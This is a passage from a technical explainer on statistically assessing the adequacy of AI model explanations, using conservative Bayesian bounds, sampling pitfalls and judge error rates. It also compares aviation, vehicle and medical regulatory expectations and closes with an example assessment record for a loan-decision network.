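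The probability that the failure rate is below 1% depends partly on what the assessor believed before the test, so this result alone does not show that the probability is 95%. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend a complete one. Zhao and colleagues warn that standard choices, such as treating all rates as equally likely, add unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic.

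Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as the probability θ that the failure rate is at most u. Among all the prior distributions that fit this belief, it finds the one that gives the least favourable answer. Let L be the limit the operator wants to claim, with u no higher than L. The worst prior puts all of θ at exactly u and everything else just above L, where a clean run is as likely as it can be for a system that breaks the limit. After n clean decisions, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

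θ(1 − u)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − u)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ ].

With θ = 0.7, u = 0.1%, L = 1% and n = 299, the sample raises the assessor's confidence from 70% to 97%. If u is also 1%, confidence stays at 70% no matter how many clean decisions the operator collects. The worst prior then puts all its weight on 1% and a rate just above it, and no sample can distinguish those two rates. So the sample only helps if the earlier evidence supports a stricter limit than the one the operator wants to claim.

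An operator may care more about the next year than about a long-run rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure in future. The same approach could give a worst-case value for the chance that the next thousand explanations are all adequate.

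### Dependent samples, new applicants and mistaken judges

All of this assumes independent samples. Suppose the 299 decisions are video frames, 23 from each of 13 drives, and judgments within a drive have a correlation of 0.1. By the earlier formula for repeated ratings, the 299 judgments are equivalent to about 93 independent ones, which support a limit of 3.2% instead of 1%. Taking one frame from each of 299 drives would largely avoid this problem.

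*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between test outcomes can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. This contradicts a belief, reported by Zhao and colleagues in 2020, that dependence hardly matters when failures are rare, though they called for more study. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that an assessor needs a certain amount of confidence before testing starts. Below that level, a long record without failures eventually lowers confidence, because the assessor would also see such a record if the outcomes were strongly linked and the system had not yet met the conditions in which it fails.

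The operational profile can change too. Suppose explanations fail for 0.2% of a bank's ordinary applicants and 6% of its self-employed ones, who make up 5% of the total. The overall failure rate is 0.49%. If the self-employed share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 1.36%, even though the network and the explanation method are the same. The bank probably had little warning, since its original sample would have included only about 15 self-employed applicants. Even if all 15 explanations were judged sound, they would not support an upper limit below 18% on that group's failure rate. The bank should sample rare groups separately and monitor the mix of applicants.

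Judges also make mistakes. If they miss a share m of inadequate explanations, a clean run of 299 supports a limit of 1%/(1 − m), which is 2% for judges who miss half. The operator can estimate m by planting false explanations among the real ones and counting how many the judges miss. The planted explanations have to resemble the errors the method actually makes, because judges who catch every absurd explanation may still approve every false one that sounds sensible. A clean run would then be no evidence that sensible-sounding false explanations are rare.

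### What aviation, vehicle and medical rules ask of one output

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) covers the evaluation of explanations across all sectors, but the requirements for individual outputs depend mainly on the sector.

Aviation has the most explicit requirement, set out in the second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. For each output relevant to a task, the applicant should work out what explanation users need (objective EXP-10) and ensure that it is valid (EXP-17). Users must also be able to judge from the explanation whether the decision is appropriate (EXP-12). The paper suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance and timing, but not the one on validity, so applicants have to propose their own test. The proofs and samples described above are reasonable candidates.

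The need for explanations depends on how the system is used. EASA expects no special explanations from a system that leaves the user's work unchanged, but it expects them from an assistant that suggests where to divert a flight. A fully autonomous system has no user who needs explanations. Investigators still need to reconstruct what happened, so the applicant should provide a way to record the inputs and outputs. The system should also give a confidence level for each output and monitor whether its inputs are within the range it was designed for.

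These guidelines are under revision. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act, and EASA (2026) took comments on a third issue of the concept paper until 12 August 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". An applicant should check the newer drafts before relying on the numbered objectives.

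The relevant documents for vehicles cover causes more than explanations. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria from four safety publications, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a triggering condition leads to an AI error that can spread through the system, and it requires safety analysis to identify such errors and faults. For an incident, the criteria include locating the fault and separating its root cause from its symptoms. According to the paper, a ranked list of features cannot do this because it contains no links from cause to effect. In one failure caused by changed brightness, SHAP ranked brightness eighth.

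Priyadershi and colleagues recommend causal models, which represent causes and effects as a network of arrows, for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. The recommendation depends partly on reading "causal" in the strict statistical sense, and they say that other readings would favour causal models less. They also stress that an explanation of the right type can still be wrong, and their own test was discouraging. On 1,996 driving clips that they had altered in seven ways, the causal model linked only three of the alterations to driving errors. Attempts to diagnose the alteration from its effects were right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common one. SHAP was unlikely to do well either, because the model it explained accounted for only about 12% of the variation in those errors.

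In US medicine, whether software explains its recommendations can determine whether the rules for medical devices apply to it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a device. One condition it quotes is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This information is the same for every patient. According to the law firm Katten's summary, the instance-wise part is relevant information about the patient, including what is known and unknown.

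A doctor could have all this information and still not know which of it determined the recommendation. The condition is therefore closer to requiring useful explanations than faithful ones. The two sectors also treat time pressure differently. EASA accepts that an explanation may have to wait until after an urgent decision, whereas the FDA, according to the National Law Review, considers urgency when deciding whether a doctor can really review the basis for a recommendation.

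### A record for the assessor

None of these documents prescribes a standard record for a single explanation. The record below would let an assessor check the main steps of the argument. In the example, the three-input network accepts (1, 1, 1), and the details about a lender using the network are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | accepted; recorded inputs (1, 1, 1); model version 2.3 |
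| Claim | x1 and x2 guarantee the acceptance for every x3 from 0 to 1 |
| Method | deletion algorithm, radius 1, order x1, x2, x3; verifier version and time limit |
| Evidence that the claim is true | proof of sufficiency; counterexamples (0, 1, 1) for x1 and (1, 0, 1) for x2; nothing undecided |
| Where else it is true | all inputs with x1 and x2 above 0.75 |
| What it leaves out | x3 added 0.2 to the score |
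| Readers and their task | loan officers who review decisions; trial results for right and wrong outputs, reported separately |
| Sample from use | 299 decisions, one per applicant, drawn at random from January to June; no inadequate explanations |
| Judges | two credit analysts, who caught 57 of 60 planted errors, so the supported limit is about 1.1% |
| Assumptions and doubt | 70% prior confidence that at most 0.1% of explanations are inadequate; who gave this figure and why |
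| Reasons to reopen the case | retraining, a self-employed share above 10%, or any inadequate explanation |
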